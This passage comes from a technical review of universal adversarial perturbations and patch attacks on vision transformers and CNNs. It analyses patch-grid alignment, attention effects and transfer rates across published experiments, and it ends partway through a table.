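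Swin has both separate patches, 4 pixels wide, and self-attention within local windows. Deng and Zhou's summed gradients for Swin followed the patches, while the gradient maps in *Does Explainability Transfer?* had a fine texture that seemed to follow the windows. If both patterns carry over to UAPs for Swin, those UAPs should have structure at two scales, and the coarser structure would come from the layout of attention.

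### Moving a sticker off the grid

If a perturbation depends on the patch grid, moving it by a fraction of a patch should weaken it more than moving it by a whole patch. Gu, Tresp and Qin tested this with stickers in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained two ResNets with the same settings as two DeiT models of similar accuracy. For each image, they optimised a sticker that exactly covered one 16-pixel patch, then moved it without re-optimising it. They repeated the test with stickers 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image.

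| Sticker width | Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 0.46% | 29.15% |
| 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 0.56% | 18.19% |
| 112 pixels | 4 pixels | 6.25% | 5.25% | 11.25% | 12.75% |
| 112 pixels | 16 pixels | 5.75% | 34.5% | 11.5% | 54% |
| 112 pixels | 64 pixels | 6% | 22% | 9.5% | 30.75% |

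The values are the shares of images that the model first classified correctly and then misclassified. Before the move, the small stickers fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of such images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%.

Shifting the small stickers by one pixel made them almost useless against all four networks, so fragility alone doesn't show that patches are involved. On the DeiT models alone, the attack recovered when the shift reached 16 pixels. Distance can't explain this, because a 16-pixel shift would then do more harm to the attack than a one-pixel shift. Sixteen pixels is the width of one patch, so after the shift the shared embedding receives the same 768 numbers as before, and the token differs only in its position embedding.

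Even if a sticker fails after a small shift, another sticker optimised for the new position may work just as well. When Gu and colleagues placed the attack at random positions, usually across several patches, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images. Croce and Hein optimised a separate sticker at each of 196 positions covering one patch and 169 positions centred where four patches meet. On DeiT-small, the stickers covering one patch reached a much higher loss on average, but after further optimisation at the most promising positions, both kinds reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

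Croce and Hein found that alignment made no particular difference to the loss for ResNet-50 or for XCiT-S, a transformer with convolutional layers that let neighbouring patches exchange information. The difference also disappeared in a DeiT model trained on adversarial examples, so training can evidently weaken the effect of alignment without any change to the patches.

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, describes alignment as a strict requirement of earlier attacks on ViTs, citing the one-pixel result from Gu and colleagues. To avoid this requirement, he trained a small convolutional network to generate a sticker, pasted it at a random position in each training image, and used the attacked model's predictions to improve the generator. The resulting stickers worked on many images and at many positions.

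| Sticker size | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 pixels | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80 × 80 pixels | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Each value is the share of images the model initially classified correctly but then assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The requirement therefore applies to stickers optimised for one position, not to every attack on a ViT. However, these stickers had to be fairly large. The 80-pixel version covers about 13% of the image and contains at least 16 complete patches wherever it is placed.

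### Would shifting weaken a universal perturbation?

Stickers are only indirect evidence about full-image UAPs, because a sticker can change a few tokens drastically, while a UAP changes all of them slightly. Most of the stickers in the shift tests were also specific to one image, and image-specific perturbations tolerate shifts poorly even in CNNs.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows what to expect from the first layer. With the filter (−2, 1, 3, −1) and a stride of 4, the attack produced the repeating pattern −ε, ε, ε, −ε. If the attacker shifts this pattern while the windows stay in place, the filter's response changes as follows.

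| Shift | Pattern in each window | Response, in units of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −, +, +, − | 7 |
| 1 | −, −, +, + | 3 |
| 2 | +, −, −, + | −7 |
| 3 | +, +, −, − | −3 |
| 4 | −, +, +, − | 7 |

A shift of half a window reverses the response, and a shift of a whole window restores it. With a stride of 1, the windows start at every pixel, so a shift only changes the order of the outputs. In a real ViT, the fooling rate should peak whenever the shift is a multiple of 16 pixels. The dips between the peaks may be shallower than in the example, because a real embedding has many filters and the later layers aren't linear.

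No one appears to have published this test for a ViT. When Park and colleagues shifted UAPs, the ones that kept part of their effect were mainly for ResNet-18. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to the model's shift-invariance. ViT-B/16's predictions are fairly consistent when clean photographs are shifted, but the argument requires the same consistency for photographs with the UAP added. A tiled perturbation could break that consistency.

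The closest work is *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022). Xu and Singh rotated, scaled, sheared and moved UAPs, or changed their brightness and contrast, before adding them to images. Ordinary UAPs often stopped working after such changes, so they trained new ones by averaging the loss over many images and random transformations at each step. The resulting UAPs were up to 23% more robust than those from the other methods they tried. Their main experiments used CNNs, and they report similar results for a ViT. But each test combined several transformations, so the effect of misaligning the UAP with the patch grid can't be separated from the effects of rotation and scaling.

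### Would averaging over grid positions help?

The patch grid affects ViTs even without an attack. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut photographs into square pieces of various sizes and shuffled them. DeiT models were most accurate when the pieces matched the patches, because shuffling then changed each patch's position but not its contents. The researchers also blacked out squares of the image. Moving these squares off the patch grid made little difference to most models, but ViT-L lost a notable amount of accuracy. They suspect that its size or training may be responsible.

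The counting failures that Hu and colleagues found in vision-language models are a newer example. Qwen3-VL, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, lost accuracy when the coloured squares were 48, 64 or 80 pixels wide, all multiples of the patch width.

Ercan averages predictions over several positions of the grid, a method he calls "phase marginalization". It helped near the outlines of objects, where a pixel's patch may mix two categories. Within 5 pixels of an outline, the score for labelling street scenes rose from 30.7 to 31.6. Eight grid positions gave no further improvement over four, and 16 gave almost none.

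Such averaging could also weaken a grid-aligned UAP. In the one-dimensional example, the responses at shifts 0 and 2 cancel exactly. In a real image made of identical tiles, moving the grid by half a patch flips the sign of waves with an odd number of cycles per patch and leaves those with an even number unchanged. If the model were linear, averaging over Ercan's four grid positions would leave only the waves with an even number of cycles per patch in both directions. Along a row, the waves with 14 and 42 cycles across the image would cancel, and those with 28 and 56 would remain.

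Averaging will probably protect less in practice, for two reasons. First, one of the four grid positions is the original, where the UAP works as intended, and a large enough lead for the wrong class there could decide the average. Second, an attacker who knows about the averaging could compute the UAP using all four positions. In the idealised case, the new pattern would then repeat every 8 pixels instead of 16, and moving the grid by half a patch would no longer weaken it.

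Apparently nobody has tested this defence against UAPs, and Ercan measured only predictions on images without an attack. His results still suggest that a defence should average the outputs rather than the embeddings, because averaging the patch embeddings before self-attention lowered the score for street scenes from 51.9% to 44.5%.

### Attention and the damage

The best evidence that attention makes some attacks more damaging comes from Gu and colleagues' sticker experiments. They measured how much of the model's total gradient fell on the attacked patch, which covers about 0.5% of the image. For the wrong class, the share was 2.21% in DeiT-small and 0.55% in ResNet-50. Attention maps also showed that the sticker drew the DeiT models' attention.

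In self-attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is

α_ij = exp(Z_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik / T)

where Z_ij is a score for how relevant token j is to token i, and T is normally 1. If one attacked patch has a score 8 points above those of the other 196 tokens, it receives about 94% of the weight. With T = 2, it receives only about 22%. Gu and colleagues raised T in this way, which made ViTs harder to fool with stickers and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images. This intervention is stronger evidence than the attention maps, because it changes the suspected cause.

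MLP-Mixer again helps separate the two explanations, because its UAPs have tiles like a ViT's but it resists stickers like a CNN. A one-patch sticker fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50 and half as often as it fooled DeiT-small. LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with self-attention, was harder to fool than the ViTs but easier than the CNNs. Swin was about as hard to fool as the CNNs, perhaps because its local windows limit how far a single patch's influence can spread.

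However, attention doesn't make transformers easier to fool with every sticker. Croce and Hein's stronger attack, which searched for the best position in each image, left the small DeiT model with 0% accuracy, ResNet-50 with 1.2% and XCiT-S with 4.1%, so the difference between DeiT and ResNet-50 nearly vanished. Naseer and colleagues found ViTs harder to fool than CNNs with universal stickers. In Shao's experiments, Swin was easier to fool than ViT-B/16, although the stickers were much larger than one patch.

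Hijacking attention may give only a small advantage when the perturbation covers the whole image. In another test, Gu and colleagues limited the change to about 8 grey levels per pixel and varied the area they attacked.

| Width of attacked area | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 32 pixels | 20.9% | 38.7% |
| 112 pixels | 98.3% | 100% |
| 224 pixels (whole image) | 100% | 100% |

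These perturbations were specific to each image, and both models failed every time, which would hide any difference between them. UAPs are weaker attacks, but those that Benz and colleagues computed also had similar success rates on ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50.

### Attention and the look

A UAP made of identical tiles can't draw attention to any one patch in the way a sticker does. Suppose that the tiles add the same vector d to every patch token. Each score Z_ij is, up to a constant factor, the product of a query q_i from token i and a key k_j from token j. If W_q and W_k are the matrices that produce queries and keys, then, ignoring the normalisation step before attention, the new score is

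(q_i + W_q d) · (k_j + W_k d) = q_i · k_j + W_q d · k_j + terms that don't depend on j

The terms that don't depend on j raise the scores of all patches equally, so they don't affect how attention is divided among them. The remaining new term favours patches whose keys match W_q d. The perturbation can therefore still redirect attention in the first layer, but the contents of the photograph determine where it goes.

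Attention also affects how the UAP looks, because it helps determine g_i, the mixture of filters in each tile. It might make the tiles more uniform across the image. Gu and colleagues found that a sticker worked about equally well on every patch of the DeiT models, even when the main object was in the centre. On the ResNets it worked best near the centre, even when the object was in a corner. They suggest this is because each patch in a ViT can interact equally with all the others. If so, an attacker gains as much from perturbing the corners as the middle. Neither effect changes where the tile boundaries lie, because every gradient still reaches the pixels through Eᵀ.

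Universal perturbations can also target attention itself. *Inheritance Attention Matrix-Based Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Vision Transformers* (2021) presents an attack called IAM-UAP, which combines attention weights into a matrix representing how the model integrates information from all the patches, then optimises a UAP to disrupt this integration. The attack achieved a "moderate attacking rate", which confirms that a universal perturbation can do damage this way.

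Patch size also affected how well ViTs resisted universal attacks in the IAM-UAP experiments. That doesn't favour either explanation, since changing the patch size changes both the width of the tiles and the number of tokens that attention relates. Comparing an IAM-UAP with an ordinary UAP for the same ViT would be more informative, because the embedding would be identical and any consistent difference in texture would have to come from the objective. Attacks that leave attention out of the gradient allow a similar comparison.

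## How well do these perturbations transfer between image classifiers?

A UAP computed on a CNN usually transfers well to other CNNs and poorly to ViTs. One computed on a ViT often fools CNNs at a moderate rate, and in some experiments it fools them more often than it fools other ViTs. The size of this asymmetry depends on the attack and the target CNN, and with one attack it disappears.

### Recent tests

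*NAT* (2025) contains the widest recent test of perturbations from a CNN, with VGG16 as the surrogate and 41 other ImageNet classifiers as targets. Its perturbations are not strictly universal, because they come from generators, which are networks that output a perturbation for each input image. However, earlier generators of this kind produced nearly the same pattern for every image. *NAT* trains each generator to disturb a single channel in one layer of VGG16, and compares the results with four older methods at the usual perturbation budget of 10/255.

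| Target | Best older method | *NAT*, one perturbation per image |
|---|---|---|
| 16 CNNs, average | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient models, average | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| 7 transformers, average | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 18.8% | 18.1% |

The values are fooling rates on 5,000 ImageNet images. The new method raised the rate by 12.5 points on the CNNs but did not raise it on the two standard ViTs. Trying 40 perturbations on each image raised the rate for ViT-B/16 to 43.8%, but an image counts as fooled if any of the 40 works, so this result is weak evidence of how well a single universal perturbation works.

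Results from the hybrid models show that neither patches nor self-attention is enough to make a target hard to fool. MobileViT combines convolutions with self-attention, and the attack fooled it on 92.1% of images. ConvMixer cuts the image into separate patches but then processes them with convolutions, and the attack fooled it on 76.1%. Convolutional layers may make these models easy targets for a perturbation from a CNN, but MaxViT also has such layers and was fooled on only 22.9% of images.

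Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tried a harder task, making classifiers label ImageNet photographs "hen" with a single perturbation. Their perturbation budget was 32/255, more than three times the usual one. CleanSheet, an earlier universal attack that uses several small CNNs as surrogates, succeeded on 63.0% of images against ResNets, 24.7% against ViTs and 27.6% against Swin. Xu and colleagues' attack, whose only surrogate is a CLIP model with a ViT image encoder, succeeded on 77.2%, 63.4% and 40.8% respectively.

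The surrogate may not account for all of the large gain against ViTs, because the new attack also randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the perturbed images during optimisation. Without these transformations, its success rate on ImageNet fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured transfer in the opposite direction in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. They computed UAPs on four ViTs with a budget of 10/255 and tested them on five older CNNs. With ordinary gradient steps, the UAP for ViT-B had an average fooling rate of 40.5%. Their own method, which slightly varies the surrogate's weights and the training images during the attack, raised the average to 54.6%. With the same method, the UAPs for the other three ViTs averaged 39.5% to 53.1%.

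Zhang and colleagues also attacked each of the five CNNs with UAPs computed on the other four. On ResNet-152, these UAPs reached 38.9% to 57.3%, while those from the ViTs reached 23.2% to 38.3%. On AlexNet, though, the UAP from ViT-B reached 59.0%, slightly more than any UAP from the other CNNs. Zhang and colleagues did not test any ViT as a target.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) included two newer architectures, the CNN ConvNeXt-B and the ViT DeiT3. Its attack needs no photographs and works by increasing the surrogate's activations.

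| Surrogate | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older CNNs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.6% | 13.9% | 59.5% |
| DeiT3 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 43.1% |

The UAP for DeiT3 hardly affected DeiT3 but fooled the older CNNs on more than 40% of images. Lee and colleagues attribute its weak effect on DeiT3 to the method having been designed for CNNs. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports a similar but milder result. An ordinary UAP made with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate had a fooling rate of 21.4% on that model and 21.7% to 31.7% on four CNNs.

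If a pattern barely works on its surrogate, a weakness shared by the models can't explain why it works on others. The older CNNs may instead be sensitive to many structured patterns, as they were to single waves and checkerboards. The asymmetry in Lee and colleagues' results shrinks to 20.0% against 13.9% when ConvNeXt-B is the target.

### Three tables that cover both directions

Three papers report results for every combination of surrogate and target. Benz and colleagues used two ViTs and four ResNets, Ye and colleagues used three DeiT models and six CNNs, and Kuvshinova and colleagues used ViT-base, DeiT-base and seven CNNs. Each percentage below is the average, excluding MLP-Mixer, over all pairs of different models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

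| | Benz and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Kuvshinova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10/255 on every pixel | 10/255 on every pixel | Full brightness range on 5% of pixels |
| Test images | Set from a NeurIPS 2017 challenge | ImageNet validation set | Most of the ImageNet validation set |
| Measure | Share misclassified, including clean errors | Fooling rate | Fooling rate |
| ViT to ViT | 37.4% (32.7–42.1%) | 28.7% (20.5–36.8%) | 32.0% (31.2–32.8%) |
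| ViT to CNN | 36.2% (21.2–46.4%) | 42.3% (22.5–56.7%) | 62.1% (10.2–98.3%) |
| CNN to ViT | 12.2% (11.6–13.5%) | 20.4% (12.7–32.3%) | 25.6% (16.7–58.3%) |
| CNN to CNN | 55.5% (46.1–66.2%) | 63.1% (39.5–95.5%) | 61.1% (8.6–98.0%) |

In all three columns, transfer from CNN to ViT has the lowest average. The columns can't be compared with each other because their measures and budgets differ. Most of these classifiers also date from 2021 or earlier. Closely related networks raise the CNN-to-CNN averages. For example, Benz and colleagues' four ResNets are two architectures, each trained in two ways.

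### Subtracting the errors on clean images

For weak transfer, images that the target already misclassified make up most of Benz and colleagues' success rates.

| Surrogate and target | Error with the UAP | Error without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 | 37.2% | 7.0% | 30.2 points |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | 12.2% | 9.3% | 2.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 22.0 points |
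| ResNet-50 to ViT-L/16 | 12.0% | 10.7% | 1.3 points |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 16.3% | 47.1 points |

Before the subtraction, the UAP for ViT-B/16 seems to do about three times as much damage to ResNet-50 as the UAP for ResNet-50 does to ViT-B/16. After the subtraction, the ratio is about ten. The UAPs for the four ResNets have almost no effect on the accuracy of the two ViTs, adding between 0.9 and 4.2 points to their error.

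The difference subtracts the old mistakes that a UAP corrects from the new ones it causes, whereas a fooling rate counts both as successes. This is one reason why Ye and colleagues report fooling rates of 12.7% to 15.1% for UAPs from CNNs on DeiT-B, the largest of their three ViTs, while the corrected figures from Benz and colleagues are so small.

Even random noise changes some labels (8% to 12% in Tsuzuku and Sato's tests on four CNNs), so the baseline for a fooling rate is above zero. None of the three tables gives the rate for noise on a ViT. If it is similar, UAPs from CNNs are only slightly better than noise at fooling DeiT-B.

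### An attack on the last-layer features

Weak transfer would be unsurprising if the UAPs barely worked on their own surrogates. Ye and colleagues' results are useful here because their attack, FG-UAP, is strong on both families. It targets the last-layer features, the list of numbers from which a classifier's final linear layer computes the class scores. If h is this list for a clean image and h′ is the list for the same image with the UAP added, the loss is

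L = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The attack changes the UAP to minimize the average L, which turns the features away from their clean direction. Multiplying h′ by a positive number leaves L unchanged, so the attack can't succeed just by making the features larger or smaller. The attack needs no labels.

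Ye and colleagues chose this layer because of neural collapse, in which well-trained networks tend to give all images of one class nearly the same last-layer features. One perturbation should therefore be able to move the features of many images together. They found that the perturbed images' features gather around a new common direction, which gave the method its full name, Feature-Gathering UAP.

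| Target, with full access | Cosine-UAP | FG-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| DeiT-S | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| DeiT-B | 69.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 96.4% |

Cosine-UAP, an earlier attack, applies cosine similarity to the class scores instead. The choice of layer made little difference for the ResNets, but FG-UAP gained 16 points on DeiT-B. So with full access, FG-UAP fools ViTs only somewhat less often than CNNs.

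The gap is much wider for transfer. The UAP for DeiT-B fooled the six CNNs on 32.7% to 56.7% of images, while none of the UAPs from those CNNs fooled DeiT-B on more than 15.1%. Even between DeiT models, the highest rate was 36.8%, from DeiT-B to the much smaller DeiT-Ti.

### Better surrogates or easier targets?

Surrogates have to be compared on the same target. Comparing ViT-to-CNN transfer with CNN-to-ViT transfer changes both the surrogate and the target, so it does not show that a ViT is the better surrogate.

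In Ye and colleagues' results, CNNs are better surrogates for attacking CNNs, and DeiTs are better surrogates for attacking DeiTs. The average fooling rate on CNN targets is 63.1% with a CNN surrogate and 42.3% with a DeiT. On DeiT targets, it is 28.7% with a DeiT surrogate and 20.4% with a CNN. For each DeiT target, both of the other DeiTs are also better surrogates than any of the six CNNs. For every CNN target except AlexNet, all the other CNNs are better surrogates than any of the three DeiTs.

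The asymmetry arises because the DeiT models are much harder to fool, whichever family the UAP comes from. An attacker targeting a ResNet is still better off using another CNN if possible. Benz and colleagues' averages support the same conclusion. When the source changes from CNNs to ViTs, the average falls from 55.5% to 36.2% on CNN targets and rises from 12.2% to 37.4% on ViT targets.

Image-specific attacks show a similar asymmetry. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), all the attacks succeeded much less often when transferred from Inception-v3, a CNN, to ViT-B/16 than in the other direction. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes transfer between the two families as difficult both ways. This is fair compared with transfer between CNNs, but it does not reflect how much weaker transfer is from CNNs to ViTs than from ViTs to CNNs.

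Two results don't fit the usual pattern. The first is from C-GNC, a targeted attack that Xu and colleagues ran with their CLIP model as the surrogate. It produced the label "hen" on 60.7% of images for ViTs but only 22.1% for ResNets. C-GNC adapts its perturbation to each image, so this is only indirect evidence about UAPs, but it fits the idea that many CNNs are easy to disturb. Almost any disturbance can make a fragile model wrong, but producing a particular wrong label requires the surrogate and the attacked model to respond to the perturbation in the same way.

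The other exception is a universal attack. Besides their sparse perturbations, Kuvshinova and colleagues tested the older method of Khrulkov and Oseledets, which changes every pixel by up to 10/255. Perturbations made for the two transformers fooled the CNNs on an average of 18.3% of images, and those made for the CNNs fooled the transformers on 17.9%, so there was almost no asymmetry. This attack was weak even with full access to the target model, and some of its results look erratic. The perturbation for the CNN DenseNet-161, for example, fooled Inception-v3 on 90.1% of images, more than three times the rate of Inception-v3's own perturbation. These results are poor evidence that the two families are equally hard to fool, but the asymmetry evidently doesn't appear with every attack.

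### Transfer between models with the same patch grid

Alignment with the patch grid does not seem to be the main reason a UAP works, because UAPs transferred poorly between models that share a grid. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 cut a 224-pixel image at the same places, but the UAP for ViT-B/16 made ViT-L/16 wrong on only 32.7% of images, compared with 93.9% for ViT-B/16 itself. Transfer between the three DeiT models, which also share a grid, was no better.

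Image-specific perturbations transferred between the two ViTs far more easily in Benz and colleagues' tests.

| Surrogate and target | UAP, budget 10/255 | Image-specific, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| ViT-L/16 to ViT-B/16 | 42.1% | 90.9% |
| ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 | 37.2% | 31.7% |
| ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50 | 31.7% | 30.9% |

The larger budget helps the image-specific attack, but it can't be the whole explanation, since that attack did slightly worse than the UAPs on ResNet-50. Making a perturbation universal seems to remove much of the benefit an attacker gets from using a related ViT, without weakening the attack against this CNN.

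One possible reason follows from the gradient formula, Eᵀ g_i. A UAP for a ViT consists of tiles built from that model's embedding filters. Another ViT with the same grid may have different filters, so it may not respond strongly to those tiles. An image-specific perturbation can also exploit the content of the photograph, which both models have learned to recognise. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, for example by checking whether UAPs transfer better between ViTs with more similar embedding filters.

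### Sparse perturbations

Kuvshinova and colleagues' sparse UAPs provide the most striking example of transfer from a ViT to a CNN. The UAP made for ViT-base, whose dots form a grid along the patch junctions, fooled ResNet-101 on 98.3% of images, compared with 94.6% for the best sparse UAP made for ResNet-101 itself. The same ViT-base UAP fooled DeiT-base, which has patches of the same size, on 32.8% of images.

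These rates are not comparable with those for faint perturbations. A dense UAP with a budget of 10/255 has a mean squared change of at most (10/255)², or about 0.0015 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changing 5% of the pixels by the full range gives up to 0.05, about 33 times as much. The real figure is lower because a pixel that is already bright can't become much brighter. The dots also create sharp, isolated contrasts, and a network may respond to these quite differently than to a faint texture.

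Results for EfficientNet, a family of CNNs designed partly by automated search, suggest that ResNets are unusually sensitive to such dots. The sparse UAP made with EfficientNet-B3 fooled that model on only 15.2% of images but fooled ResNet-101 on 76.7%. EfficientNets were also hard to transfer to. The fooling rate was 22.1% from ViT-base to EfficientNet-B0 and 27.8% in the opposite direction, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

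The sparse UAP for Inception-v3 fooled ViT-base on 58.3% of images, compared with 52.5% for ViT-base's own sparse UAP. The Inception-v3 UAP did better even though Kuvshinova and colleagues had to crop it, because Inception-v3 takes larger images. They compare the arrangement of dots for most of the CNNs to Sobol points, a mathematical sequence that fills a square evenly. An arrangement not fitted to the patch grid can therefore fool a ViT more often than one that follows the grid.

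A transferred perturbation can fool a model more often than one computed on that model, because the sparse attack maximises the disturbance in one hidden layer rather than the fooling rate. The Inception-v3 result is also an outlier, since perturbations from the other six CNNs had fooling rates of only 17.3% to 29.8% on ViT-base.

### The MLP-Mixer anomaly

In Benz and colleagues' experiments, MLP-Mixer failed under every UAP. When the UAPs were made on the six ViTs and ResNets, the error on the two Mixer models was always between 95.3% and 96.0%. Results varied more for every other target. The error of the standard ResNet-50, for example, ranged from 26.0% to 63.3% depending on which other model the UAP was made on.

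Other results make this figure hard to believe. In the same paper, an image-specific attack transferred from ResNet-50 made Mixer-B/16 misclassify only 28.4% of images, despite a larger budget of 16/255. Mixer-B/16 was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur (47.0% on average, compared with 39.2%), which would be surprising if almost any faint pattern could defeat it.

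*NAT* provides a more direct comparison, because its generators produce nearly universal patterns and use the same budget of 10/255. All five methods it tested had fooling rates of only 24.6% to 32.4% on an MLP-Mixer. The measure is different, but that can't account for the gap. An image that a model misclassifies under attack either had a wrong label before or changed its label, so

error under attack ≤ clean error + fooling rate

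Mixer-B/16 misclassifies 23.5% of ImageNet's validation images without an attack. Even with the strongest of the five attack methods, its error rate would be at most about 56%.

MLP-Mixer may have a weakness that Benz and colleagues' UAPs exploit and the generators miss, but UAPs from ViTs and ResNets would all have to exploit it equally well. A mistake in the evaluation, such as adding the perturbation at the wrong scale when MLP-Mixer is the target, would also produce uniformly high error rates, though nothing in the paper shows that this happened. The figure needs replication, ideally with random noise of the same budget as a control. If noise also pushed the error above 95%, the cause would be the evaluation or a general fragility of those particular models, not something UAPs have in common.

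## What makes a perturbation transfer further, and does it keep the grid?

The tiles in a ViT's UAP follow that model's patch grid, and their textures suit its patch embedding. Another ViT may differ in both. If it has 14-pixel patches, for example, 16-pixel tiles line up with its grid only every 112 pixels, and the patches in between contain the texture at changing offsets. These offsets can weaken or reverse a filter's response, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so the perturbation would push different tokens in conflicting directions.

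This argument doesn't apply to CNNs, which have no patch grid. A small convolutional filter responds to the boundary between two tiles as it would to any other edge, and a tiled pattern has long straight edges across the whole image. The repetition should also help, since plain stripes and checkerboards already fool CNNs. Transfer results for ordinary classifiers fit this view, because UAPs from ViTs usually fool CNNs more often than UAPs from CNNs fool ViTs. A mismatched grid could therefore explain weak transfer only between ViTs, and UAPs transfer poorly even between ViTs that share a grid.

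### Repeating one small texture

The closest thing to a test of grid alignment comes from TSC-UAP, a method designed for CNNs and presented in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*. The method optimises one small square texture and fills the image with copies of it. Each step adds up the gradients from all the copies, so the copies stay identical.

The idea came from a UAP for ResNet-50 that looked like coral in the corners but not in the centre. Pasting four copies of a small coral-like piece into the centre raised the fooling rate from 80.3% to 84.3% without further optimisation. The fooling rate depends heavily on the number of copies. A texture repeated four times fooled ResNet-50 on 87.2% of images, but each copy alone fooled it on only 18.5% to 23.3%.

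The researchers divided the 224-pixel image width by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which gives textures 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels wide. None of these matches the 16-pixel width of ViT-B/16's patches. Only the 112-pixel texture spans a whole number of patches (seven), so all its copies have the same position relative to the patch grid. The 56-pixel texture spans three and a half patches, so its copies start alternately at a patch boundary and in the middle of a patch. Each further halving of the width doubles the number of different starting positions within a patch.

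| Texture width | Offsets from the patch grid, per direction | ViT-B/16 itself | From ViT-B/16 to four CNNs | From four CNNs to ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels (no repetition) | 1 | 21.4% | 26.6% | 16.9% |
| 112 pixels | 1 | 76.8% | 43.0% | 18.4% |
| 56 pixels | 2 | 42.6% | 49.8% | 20.1% |
| 28 pixels | 4 | 37.2% | 54.3% | 19.0% |
| 14 pixels | 8 | 31.3% | 45.9% | 16.5% |
| 7 pixels | 16 | 24.5% | 42.8% | 19.6% |

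The values are fooling rates with a budget of 10/255, and the last two columns are averages over ResNet-50, VGG19, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2.

Among the repeated textures, the one that fits the patch grid fooled ViT-B/16 by far the most often, and the fooling rate fell each time the number of offsets doubled. We would expect this from the shared embedding, because when copies of a texture have different offsets, their gradients point toward different changes to it and partly cancel.

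A smaller texture also gives the attacker fewer values to choose, which could weaken the attack regardless of the grid. The CNNs provide a rough control for this. Shrinking the texture from 112 to 28 pixels leaves a sixteenth as many values, yet it strengthened the attack on three of the four CNNs when the attacker had full access to them. On ViT-B/16, the same change cut the fooling rate by more than half. Having fewer values to choose is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for that drop.

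The first row is the weak point in this comparison. A UAP without repetition can take any form that a repeated one can, so it should do at least as well if it is well optimised. Yet the UAP in the first row was far weaker than the one Benz and colleagues computed for the same architecture with the same budget. The optimisation evidently went badly, perhaps because it used only 1,000 images. Some of the jump to 76.8% may come from repetition making a difficult search easier.

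Transfer to CNNs follows a different pattern. All four CNNs were easiest to fool with the 28-pixel texture, which was less than half as effective on ViT-B/16 as the 112-pixel one. Repetition on a scale that suits CNNs is enough to explain this, because small textures also improve transfer when the surrogate is a CNN and there is no patch grid to give up. From ResNet-50 to VGG19, for instance, the fooling rate rose from 53.0% without repetition to 80.1% with the 28-pixel texture. So although a texture that appears at several offsets can't depend on a particular alignment with the patches, these results don't show that giving up the grid helps a perturbation transfer to CNNs.

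In the other direction, repetition hardly helped. No texture from a CNN fooled ViT-B/16 on more than 23.9% of images, at any width.

### Using less of the surrogate

Other methods are meant to stop the perturbation from relying on details specific to the surrogate. Most of this work concerns image-specific perturbations. Wei, Chen and colleagues introduced two influential techniques in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022). One ignores part of the gradient that passes through self-attention, and the other perturbs only a random subset of patches at each step.

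The first technique is easiest to see in the output of self-attention for token i,

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where α_ij is the attention weight and v_j is the information that token j passes on. A small change to the image affects o_i in two ways:

do_i = Σ_j α_ij dv_j + Σ_j v_j dα_ij

The first sum describes changes in the information the tokens pass on, and the second describes changes in where the attention goes. The attack drops the second sum by treating the attention weights as constants. This makes it weaker in principle against the surrogate. But if attention patterns differ between models more than the information passed on does, the second sum would have helped little against other models. Perturbing random subsets of the patches has a similar purpose, because it keeps the attack from relying on a precise combination of all of them.

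Neither technique removes the cause of the tiles, because the gradient still reaches the pixels through the patch embedding. Choosing random patches could even make the grid more visible, since neighbouring patches receive updates at different steps and from different gradients.

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) compares several such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The paper's own attack weakens the gradients in parts of the transformer, rescales each token's gradient according to the size of its activations, and blurs the perturbed image slightly at each step. The averages below are for perturbations made on ViT-B/16, with the target models grouped by how they read their input.

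| Attack | CaiT, DeiT and ConViT (separate 16-pixel patches) | PiT, Visformer and LeViT (overlapping windows at the input) | Four CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
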